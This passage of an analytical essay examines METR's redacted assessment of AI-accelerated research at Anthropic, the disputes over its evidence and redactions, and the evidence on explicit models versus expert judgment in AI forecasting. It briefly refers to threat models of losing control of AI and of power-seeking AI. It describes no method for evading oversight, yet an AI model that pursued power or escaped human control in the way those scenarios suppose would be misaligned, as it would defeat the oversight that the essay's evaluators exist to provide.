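The AI Futures Project wanted to know how much of the speedup AI itself had caused, and Lifland and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.7. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, which is close to their estimate. The table repeats this calculation with different AI shares, for METR's central figure and the two others METR said wouldn't surprise it.

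| Overall speedup | AI causes 20% | AI causes 50% | AI causes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.73 | 2.41 |

Outsiders can argue about which row is right because METR published the benchmark results. They have much less evidence for choosing a column, which matters just as much. With an overall speedup of 2, lowering AI's share from 80% to 20% reduces the factor from 1.74 to 1.15. A factor of 1.74 surprised almost everybody, while 1.15 is at the bottom of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026.

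In Lifland and colleagues' model, a factor of 1.7 or more had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. They kept the model and its parameter distributions but discarded every simulation run that didn't match the new figure. In the remaining runs, the median date for an AI able to replace the best human researchers was February 2027. The dates were later when they kept only runs that had also shown a factor of 1.2 in May, because typical runs that reached 1.7 in November had been speeding up more sharply than these.

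This procedure answers the question "what does the model predict if METR is right?" Someone less sure of METR can use Bayes' rule instead. Suppose METR would report a factor of about 1.7 in 80% of cases where the true factor was at least that high, and in 10% of cases where it was lower. Starting from the model's 4%, the chance that the true factor is at least 1.7 becomes

(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

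If METR would make that mistake only 1% of the time, the answer is 77%. These error rates are invented, and nobody should rely entirely on the model's 4%, since the model may have been badly wrong. But the redactions matter, because a reader who could examine METR's evidence would have some basis for choosing between the two error rates, and so between 25% and 77%.

Filtering also leaves the model's structure unchanged. The surviving runs had low probability under the model, and they may have reached 1.7 through a combination of inputs that bears little resemblance to what happened at Anthropic.

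Two other methods supplement the filtered model. Extrapolating Anthropic's graph of how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating its employees' estimates of their own speedup gives mid-2028. Neither method needs METR's guess about AI's share, but both depend on what Anthropic and its staff report about themselves, so they are only partly independent evidence.

The update gives 2027 as all its authors' final estimate, barring a deliberate slowdown. Before November, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest estimate, gave only a 50% chance of arrival before 2029. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

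### Rerunning the public part

| Claim | What an outsider can redo | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising 1.9 times as fast | Fit other trends to the published points | The scores of unreleased models |
| Progress overall is about twice as fast | Compare this with the benchmark result | The intermediate measures METR saw |
| AI causes about 80% of the current speedup | Look for other causes in public data | METR's reasons |
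| AI alone speeds up progress 1.7-fold | The arithmetic | Both inputs |
| AI will probably replace the best researchers in 2027 | Run the model with a different factor | The factor of 1.7 and the forecasters' own adjustments |

People began testing the first row almost immediately. A commenter in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) used Claude to redraw METR's graph without trend lines, then with public models only, and then with only Anthropic's Opus models. The commenter guessed that scores had jumped when Mythos, a more powerful series, arrived, and had then risen somewhat faster than before. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the points quite well. If AI caused 80% of that change in slope, the factor attributed to AI would be about 1.5 instead of 1.7.

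The public data alone would have supported a weaker conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Including the internal models makes that argument hard to maintain and raises the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9. For the evidence from those models, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's scores and METR's word.

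The third row faces a more serious challenge, which the blogger Nostalgebraist, who had also criticised Cotra's biological anchors model, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on the public index started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that speedup to AI assistance, because coding agents weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, Nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup shouldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's.

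METR agrees with Nostalgebraist that factors other than AI assistance mattered in late 2025, but disagrees about why progress was still so fast a year later. To settle this, a reviewer would want to see how much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, how much came from other changes, and how long researchers took to find each one. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them. Nostalgebraist's explanation may well be wrong, but the public report doesn't contain enough evidence to refute it.

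Others have built on METR's conclusions, and their reasoning is easy to follow until it depends on redacted material. Cotra calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Suppose half of the earlier growth in effective compute came from better software and half from larger training runs. If training runs keep growing at the earlier pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If software originally supplied two-thirds of the growth, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

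Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally, multiplying labour alone by four only doubles output. Making software improve two to three times as fast therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra ends up at roughly 10 times. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, Anthropic's employees put their own speedup at about 12 on average. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, though METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

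A critic can change any step of the calculation. For example, if AI caused only half of the doubling, the version that gave 9 gives a little over 3. The calculation is a good model of how to publish an argument, but it doesn't make its starting point any more certain.

Tom Davidson, who built the model with a feedback loop in 2023, also cites a conclusion that outsiders can't check. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion in AI's abilities afterwards. One reason for doubt is that some improvements to algorithms may appear only when companies train larger models, which would slow progress if computing power stopped growing. As evidence against this, Davidson cites METR's conclusion that there are no foreseeable bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

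### Just under two

A second METR document published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers Anthropic's August report assessing its own models. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The disagreement was about how to describe the size of the speedup from AI. According to Brinsa, the public version of the August report called the speedup significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested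 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. According to Cotra, the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

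METR's private access worked well here. Readers of the public version could not have known how close Anthropic's own estimate was to the threshold. METR could compare the two versions, object to the wording and tell the public why, without revealing technical secrets.

METR had also publicly disagreed with Anthropic before, when its May 2026 review found that the company's February report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, METR thought the report's survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

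### Cotra's case against opaque judgment

Six weeks before METR's assessment appeared, Cotra had argued that evaluators should avoid this situation. In her view, the science of losing control of AI is so young that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to confirm or disprove, and an evaluator who enters a company and returns with a verdict doesn't help much. If evaluators published their evidence, as scientists do, outsiders would have to trust only that they weren't lying.

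She expects three benefits. Companies would learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which is hard to arrange privately between competitors. Outside scientists, who stand to lose from a catastrophe and gain little from faster progress, could help set standards. And everyone could see which evaluators do good work, so a company would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly one.

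Cotra accepted that evaluators have limited time and that companies will redact trade secrets. METR had described its methods in its August investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, but had not shared its prompts or code. She still thought a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she could, which nobody could say of the November assessment.

The first benefit she describes is in tension with Anthropic's reason for the redactions. Because companies read each other's publications closely, public evidence can improve safety but also expose trade secrets. Publishing how to train a model to behave well usually helps everyone, but evidence about risk that shows how fast a company's research is going, and why, may also show other companies how to speed up.

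### The case for confidentiality

Anthropic's argument for the redactions has some merit. If better software is driving progress, an account of what worked would be valuable to competitors, and publishing it might speed up the race that worries people. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. Companies can also refuse access altogether. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but found them acceptable if the alternative was no report.

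However, Anthropic had a stake in the decision. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that the company was preparing what could be the largest stock offering ever. Its stated reason also seems to fit some of the redacted material better than the rest. A description of a new training method would plainly help a rival. An estimate of how quickly algorithms are improving would less clearly do so, unless it revealed where the improvement came from. Outsiders can't tell how often the redacted estimates would have revealed that.

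When readers can't see the evidence, they have to judge the evaluator instead. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) answers its title question with a flat no. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke its access at will. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR assigned a colleague without that conflict to review their work.

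These ties would matter less if METR could publish its evidence, because critics could then check it for mistakes without having to consider METR's motives. There are still some reasons to trust METR. Its review in May was fairly critical, and Mowshowitz notes that its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't confirming what it already believed. It is also unclear which answer a biased evaluator would have given, since rapid progress at Anthropic alarms regulators but may well appeal to investors.

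### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic. He asked for either the complete METR safety report or an explanation of each cut by 4 December, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic answered on the day of the deadline. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, wrote that it could provide neither the full report nor the missing information, because the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. The letter gives this general reason without explaining each redaction. White said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify, calling this "a trade-off, and one that we continue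 to assess."

Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a second letter asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. As of 5 December, that deadline had not passed. Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason not to show it in confidence to a few legislators, even though it could leak. In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

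### Between full disclosure and none

METR and Anthropic have been trying partial arrangements for handling withheld evidence since October 2025. For that month's pilot, covered in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its draft both with and without redactions. METR also used an unredacted copy for its March 2026 review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and discussed the redactions in that review. Anthropic requested no specific redactions for METR to comment on in the February report on automated research, but that report relied heavily on non-public evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark each place where such evidence had influenced its reviewers, but did not assess whether Anthropic had been right to leave it out.

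A company gives up almost nothing by marking which conclusions depend on hidden evidence, and the marking is very useful to an auditor. Because METR did this in November, forecasters can keep the benchmark result and discount the rest. But this works only if the evaluator feels free to criticise redactions, and METR acknowledged that its willingness to do so could affect its future access to companies.

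An evaluator could give every estimate twice, once from the public evidence alone and once from everything it saw. If METR had put AI's share of the speedup at 50% based on the public evidence and 80% based on all the evidence, readers would know how much the withheld evidence changed the estimate. They could then choose a figure in between, depending on how much they trusted METR. METR could publish both numbers without revealing anything about Anthropic's methods.

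A second evaluator could also read the same confidential material and write down its own estimate before seeing METR's, as experts do in the first round of a Delphi study. The UK's AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic on the safety of its models, and might be better placed than a committee of MPs to interpret training data. If both evaluators arrived at about 80%, an outsider would have much better grounds for using the figure, even without seeing the reasoning behind it.

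Evaluators can also supplement private evidence with public tests. On 20 November METR released *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses only models that anyone can buy. Work like this is far easier to check, but according to the rest of its title, these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". It also can't cover the unreleased models, which determined whether the evidence pointed to a single jump or a lasting acceleration.

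Redactions could also expire. A method that gives Anthropic an advantage in late 2026 may be common knowledge a year later. The company could agree in advance to release each redacted passage after a fixed period unless it could justify a further delay. Outsiders could then check whether METR had judged the evidence well. That check would come too late for anyone deciding what to do about AI in 2027, but it would help people judge how much to trust the next assessment.

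In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would learn much more about the company, but unless the redaction rules also change, the gap between what they know and what anyone else can check would widen.

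## Have explicit models forecast AI better than holistic judgments?

Publishing a model lets outsiders find its mistakes, but doesn't make its forecasts more accurate than an expert's hunch. By late 2026, enough AI forecasts had come due to compare some of them with what happened. Many people had expected slower progress, whatever their method. Nobody has yet fairly compared elaborate models with holistic judgments using forecasts made in advance on the same questions, so the evidence comes from looser comparisons.

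### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared past forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with the latest figures. He noted whether each forecast had been too slow or too fast.

| Question | Who answered | Forecast | What happened |
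|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
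| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | Over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026, though without formal validation when Todd wrote |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The outcomes of three of his own five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the other two forecasts were much too slow.

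He gives two reasons for his errors. He didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the older trend. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, although low scores tend to grow by multiplication. A rise from 2% to 4% is then as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like one from 10% to 12%. A written calculation would probably have exposed the second mistake without resolving whether the faster trend would last.

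Company leaders' forecasts score well only if the scoring is generous. Todd says that anyone who read their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have done well. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress* calls this "definitively false", and puts AI's share at about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that goes into production. If a forecast that takes three times as long as stated to come true counts as nearly right, then the forecasters who expected a three-hour time horizon by December and saw it in April deserve credit too.

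A different group of forecasters did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025 about benchmark scores at the end of that year. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median predictions were almost exact on FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and RE-Bench (1.1, against 1.13). They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software (88%, against 80.9%), and too low on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles (62%, against 82%).

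The same people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. Many of those who gave reasons had multiplied the survey's starting figure, $4.7 billion, by two or three. That figure was out of date, but even tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion. Their growth rate was also wrong, since revenue grew almost fivefold. On Cybench, by contrast, a simple calculation would have helped some forecasters, who went wrong because they argued from how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend.

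Experts haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with what had happened and judged them "just right" overall.

### Forecasters against a straight line

The 2022 persuasion tournament offers a more formal test, because participants gave probabilities before anyone knew the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute looked at four questions about AI, three about benchmark scores and one about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across all four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

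The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters' probabilities for these four outcomes score about 0.82 on average and the experts' about 0.58, so both groups did worse than if they had said 50% every time.

These four failures are effectively one observation, because all four questions depended on how quickly language models improved. A forecaster who was wrong about that would be wrong about all of them. If progress had been slower and none of the four outcomes had occurred, the same probabilities would have scored about 0.01 for the superforecasters and 0.08 for the experts, and the superforecasters would have looked excellent on equally little evidence.

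The institute also compared the participants with two simple explicit models, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants beat neither model on the 38 questions with known answers. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change model, but it didn't beat the trend model.

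This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of calculation and judgment, and calculation did well. But the 38 questions also covered subjects such as bioweapons and renewable energy, and many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change is hard to beat on those questions, though it would have done very badly on the maths benchmarks. The forecasters also weren't pessimistic about all technology, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

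### How fast is reality compared with AI 2027?

The *AI 2027* story contained dozens of checkable statements, and its forecasters checked them in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each quantity a pace, where 1 means that reality was keeping up with the story and 0.5 means that it was moving half as fast. For example, the story had AI companies reaching valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, which on a simple count is a third of the predicted pace. But its revenue was slightly ahead of the story, at about $20 billion compared with the predicted $18 billion.

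They put the overall pace at roughly 65% of the story's. In the story, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after 32 months, at the end of 2027.

The 65% comes from averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, which would bring the jump forward to about May 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also reported these figures but thought they were worse indicators. A reader who disagrees can see that the choice changes the date by about seven months.

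The result for the time horizon, which the old timeline model relied on heavily, also depends on which predicted curve is used for comparison. Progress was at 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of that model, but at 66% of the pace predicted by the curve on the website, which contained the coding error. The same data can therefore make the forecast look slightly cautious or much too aggressive. Readers in 2025 had seen only the website curve on the graph.

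The estimate has since gone up. Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note giving about 75% as of July, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%. New data explains part of the rise, but the list of predictions also changed. It no longer includes the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. One of these was far off. The story had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85%, but the best score was 74.5%. Removing expired predictions is reasonable, but it makes the new figure hard to compare with the old one.

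In August, the speedup that AI gave to research was well behind the story's schedule, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting value. In November, Lifland and colleagues took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that a closely related speedup was five months ahead of schedule. Research at Anthropic can't have accelerated enough in that time to explain the change, so most of it must have come from new estimates of the speedup, which nobody measures directly.

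One weakness of the grading is that the people who made the predictions also chose the measures and graded the results, though they published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and its outcome so that anyone can regrade them. Another is that the grades apply to a story, and the team picked its date before finishing their model. A good grade for *AI 2027* is therefore evidence that its writers have good judgment about AI, but much weaker evidence that their equations were right.

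The models' equations have a mixed forecasting record. Scott Alexander reckons that the biological anchors forecast for transformative AI was about twenty years too late, and the AI Futures Project's newer model assigned less than a 4% chance to the speedup implied by METR's November figures. Those figures also surprised people who had relied on judgment alone.

### When formulas beat experts

Psychologists have compared fixed rules, such as formulas, with expert judgment since the 1950s. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies of predictions such as whether patients would recover or prisoners would reoffend. In almost every one, the rule did at least as well as the experts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 such studies and found the rules about 10% more accurate on average. The rules were clearly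 better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were clearly better in 6–16%.

The main reason seems to be that a formula always weighs the same facts the same way, while an expert may weigh them differently from one day to the next. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even formulas with randomly chosen weights could beat experts, as long as each factor pushed the prediction in the right direction. Medical diagnosis is a partial exception. The few studies that compare diagnostic rules with doctors' judgment seldom find the rules superior, and the differences often arise because either the rule or the doctors have a lower threshold for diagnosing illness, which catches more disease but raises more false alarms.

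How much of this carries over to AI depends on the question. A parole board has thousands of earlier prisoners to learn from, and the next prisoner will resemble them. Forecasting next year's revenue or benchmark scores is fairly similar, since forecasters have a few years of data and can soon check the answer. The tournament's result for simple trends fits the older research well.

Forecasting when AI will replace all of a company's programmers is different because there are no past cases from which to estimate weights, so people choose the important inputs by judgment. A model's consistency can't help much either, because its advantage builds up over many similar decisions and this event will happen once. Meehl's research is no evidence that a model of human extinction will beat an expert's estimate, since nobody even knows which factors to include in such a model.

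### When does breaking up a question help?

The evidence on decomposition has similar limits. In *Judgmental decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong had 280 people estimate quantities either directly or by multiplying estimates of their parts. Decomposition made the answers more accurate when the quantity was very large and people were very unsure of it, but often made them less accurate for more familiar quantities.

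Breaking an estimate into parts and multiplying them can be more or less accurate than guessing directly, depending on the errors in the parts. Suppose a person's direct guesses are usually wrong by a factor of ten. If they instead multiply six parts with independent errors, each typically a factor of 1.5, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7. If each error is typically a factor of three, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 15, which is worse than guessing directly. If all six errors of that size go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 729.

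So decomposition helps when people know the parts much better than the whole. That was true of some parts of the ransomware model, where police and insurers keep records. It is doubtful that it's true of Joseph Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe, since nobody has observed how often humanity contains a power-seeking AI. The experiments also used questions whose answers the researchers could look up. For catastrophe, nobody can measure how wrong a direct guess or the product of the steps' probabilities usually is.

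### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) gives the best argument against following a single explicit chain of reasoning. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into questions, gives a best guess for each and accepts whatever the guesses imply. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar plans, and gives each a limited weight based on how likely it is to survive further investigation.

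Karnofsky's main objection to the first method is that one bad number, or one missing step, can ruin the answer. His example is the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, which means freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson listed ten conditions and gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. If each is 65%, the chance of success is about 1.3%. If one of them should have been one in 100,000, the chance falls to about one in five million, however carefully Hanson estimated the other nine.

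Adjusting the result for uncertainty doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Karnofsky imagines comparing a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people to colonise space. The sequence thinker cuts the first estimate by 50% for weak evidence and by another 50% for doubts about the organisation. They cut the second by 95% for speculative calculations, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts prefer vaccination and 95% because charities like the first have a better record. These successive cuts divide the first estimate by four and the second by 8,000. If space research initially looked 10,000 times as good, it would still look five times as good after the cuts.

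A cluster thinker won't give such an uncertain calculation that much weight, however large its result. Karnofsky says successful forecasting systems work similarly, combining several models without letting the most extreme one dominate. The tournament gives him some support, because the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's.

His argument has two limits for forecasting a date or a probability. He claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, and that it can settle a decision without settling what to believe about any of its parts. A funder may be able to work like that, but a forecaster still has to produce a number. Cluster thinking also tends to pull people towards conventional expectations, which have recently been wrong about AI. Todd underestimated the pace of progress partly because he forecast a rate between a surprising new trend and a familiar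 old one. Anyone who gave weight to a thousand AI researchers' opinions about unsolved maths problems would have been further off than someone who ignored those opinions.

Karnofsky still thinks the world needs more explicit chains of reasoning, because they generate unusual ideas and others can criticise them, whereas he finds it very hard to explain how he weighs his perspectives. But he adds that transparency "should not be confused with rationality of thought". At GiveWell he used detailed calculations to investigate charities, then limited their influence on the final recommendation.

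### Adjusting the model's answer

AI forecasters usually make a similar compromise by publishing an all-things-considered forecast alongside their model's output. In 2025, the *AI 2027* timeline model gave Eli Lifland a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. He moved his overall forecast to 2030, mostly because he suspected the model had mistakes he hadn't found.

In August 2026 Lifland wrote that he was glad he had done this and that 2030 now looked closer to the truth. He had been right about the mistakes, since correcting them and revising the model moved the forecast from one of its two methods back by 27 months. But three months later he and his colleagues expected an even more capable AI to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If they are right, December 2028 was already too late, and the adjustment made the forecast worse even though he was right about the model's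 mistakes.

Meehl thought people should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that the professor has just broken a leg, you should ignore the formula because you know a specific fact that it didn't include. A general feeling that the formula might be missing something is a much weaker reason to overrule it.

Robert Fildes and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies where staff could adjust a computer's figures. The adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help, perhaps because staff made them when they knew about something specific, such as a promotion, while small ones often reduced accuracy. These companies could check their forecasts against sales every month, but AI forecasters can't make such regular checks for the milestones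 that matter most.

Adjusting a model's output by judgment brings back some of the opacity that the model removed, and larger adjustments bring back more. The superforecasters' direct estimate for transformative AI by 2070 was about a ninth of what the biological anchors model gave with their inputs, and nearly all of that gap was unexplained. Brendan Halstead made a much smaller adjustment in August 2026. The model he adjusted gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

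Halstead's reasons for an earlier date were that AI may already be as good as experts at choosing experiments and that companies' spending plans had grown since the team last updated its data. His reasons for a later date were that AI systems might be held back by poor judgment, bad alignment, or problems nobody has thought of. He gave only one total for their combined effect, so a reader who rejects one reason can't work out what his forecast should become.

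Halstead's 60% total doesn't show how much he trusts the model or how likely he thinks an Automated Coder is by 2030 if the model is badly wrong. If he thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is badly wrong, his total implies a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 in that case. If he thinks there is a one in three chance that the model is badly wrong, the implied figure is 40%.

For a later stage of the same forecast, Halstead more usefully built his judgment into the model. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the design and production of chips, so some of its runs take implausibly long to get from an Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. He gave each run a maximum length for this stage, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. To allow for unknown delays, he also gave a quarter of the runs a minimum of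 six months. These numbers are guesses, but someone else can change them and rerun the model to see the effect.

### Keeping a record of adjustments

A short list would still help a forecaster who can't write a rule like Halstead's. The invented example below is for a forecaster whose model gives a 70% chance of some milestone by 2030.

| Reason | Change in percentage points | When to remove it |
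|---|---|---|
| Training data may run short | −6 | The model includes a limit on data |
| AI already chooses experiments better than the model assumes | +4 | The modeller updates that input |
| Mistakes that nobody has found | −8 | Shrinks as outsiders review the code |
| Final forecast | 60% | |

A critic who expects plenty of data can remove the first adjustment and get 66%. The last column prevents the forecaster from counting the data shortage twice, which would happen if the modeller later added a limit on data and the forecaster kept cutting the result out of habit. For probabilities near 0% or 100%, changes in the odds work better than changes in percentage points, because subtracting ten points from 5% gives a negative probability.

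In his August forecast, for example, Kokotajlo set his median for the Automated Coder one month earlier than the model's. He explained that events were unfolding at about 75% of the pace *AI 2027* had predicted, which pointed to mid-2027.

A record also lets people check whether adjustments improve forecasts, although this takes many questions. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability on every question, a forecaster lowers each one to 60%, and the true probability is 70%. By a rough calculation, it would take about 230 independent questions to be 95% sure that the model's Brier score comes out better. No one will have that many independent results on the arrival of advanced AI. Forecasters could reach that number by also using their models to predict things like next quarter's revenue and benchmark scores, and publishing the figures before and after adjustment.

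AI could make such a test easy to run. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on traditional questions. Researchers could have one of these forecasters answer hundreds of questions about AI progress, first unaided and then with an explicit model's output, and compare the scores. Alexander says that nobody yet knows how far this skill declines on less traditional questions, such as conditional ones. The test could therefore show which method better predicts AI progress over the next year without showing which better estimates the risk of a catastrophe.
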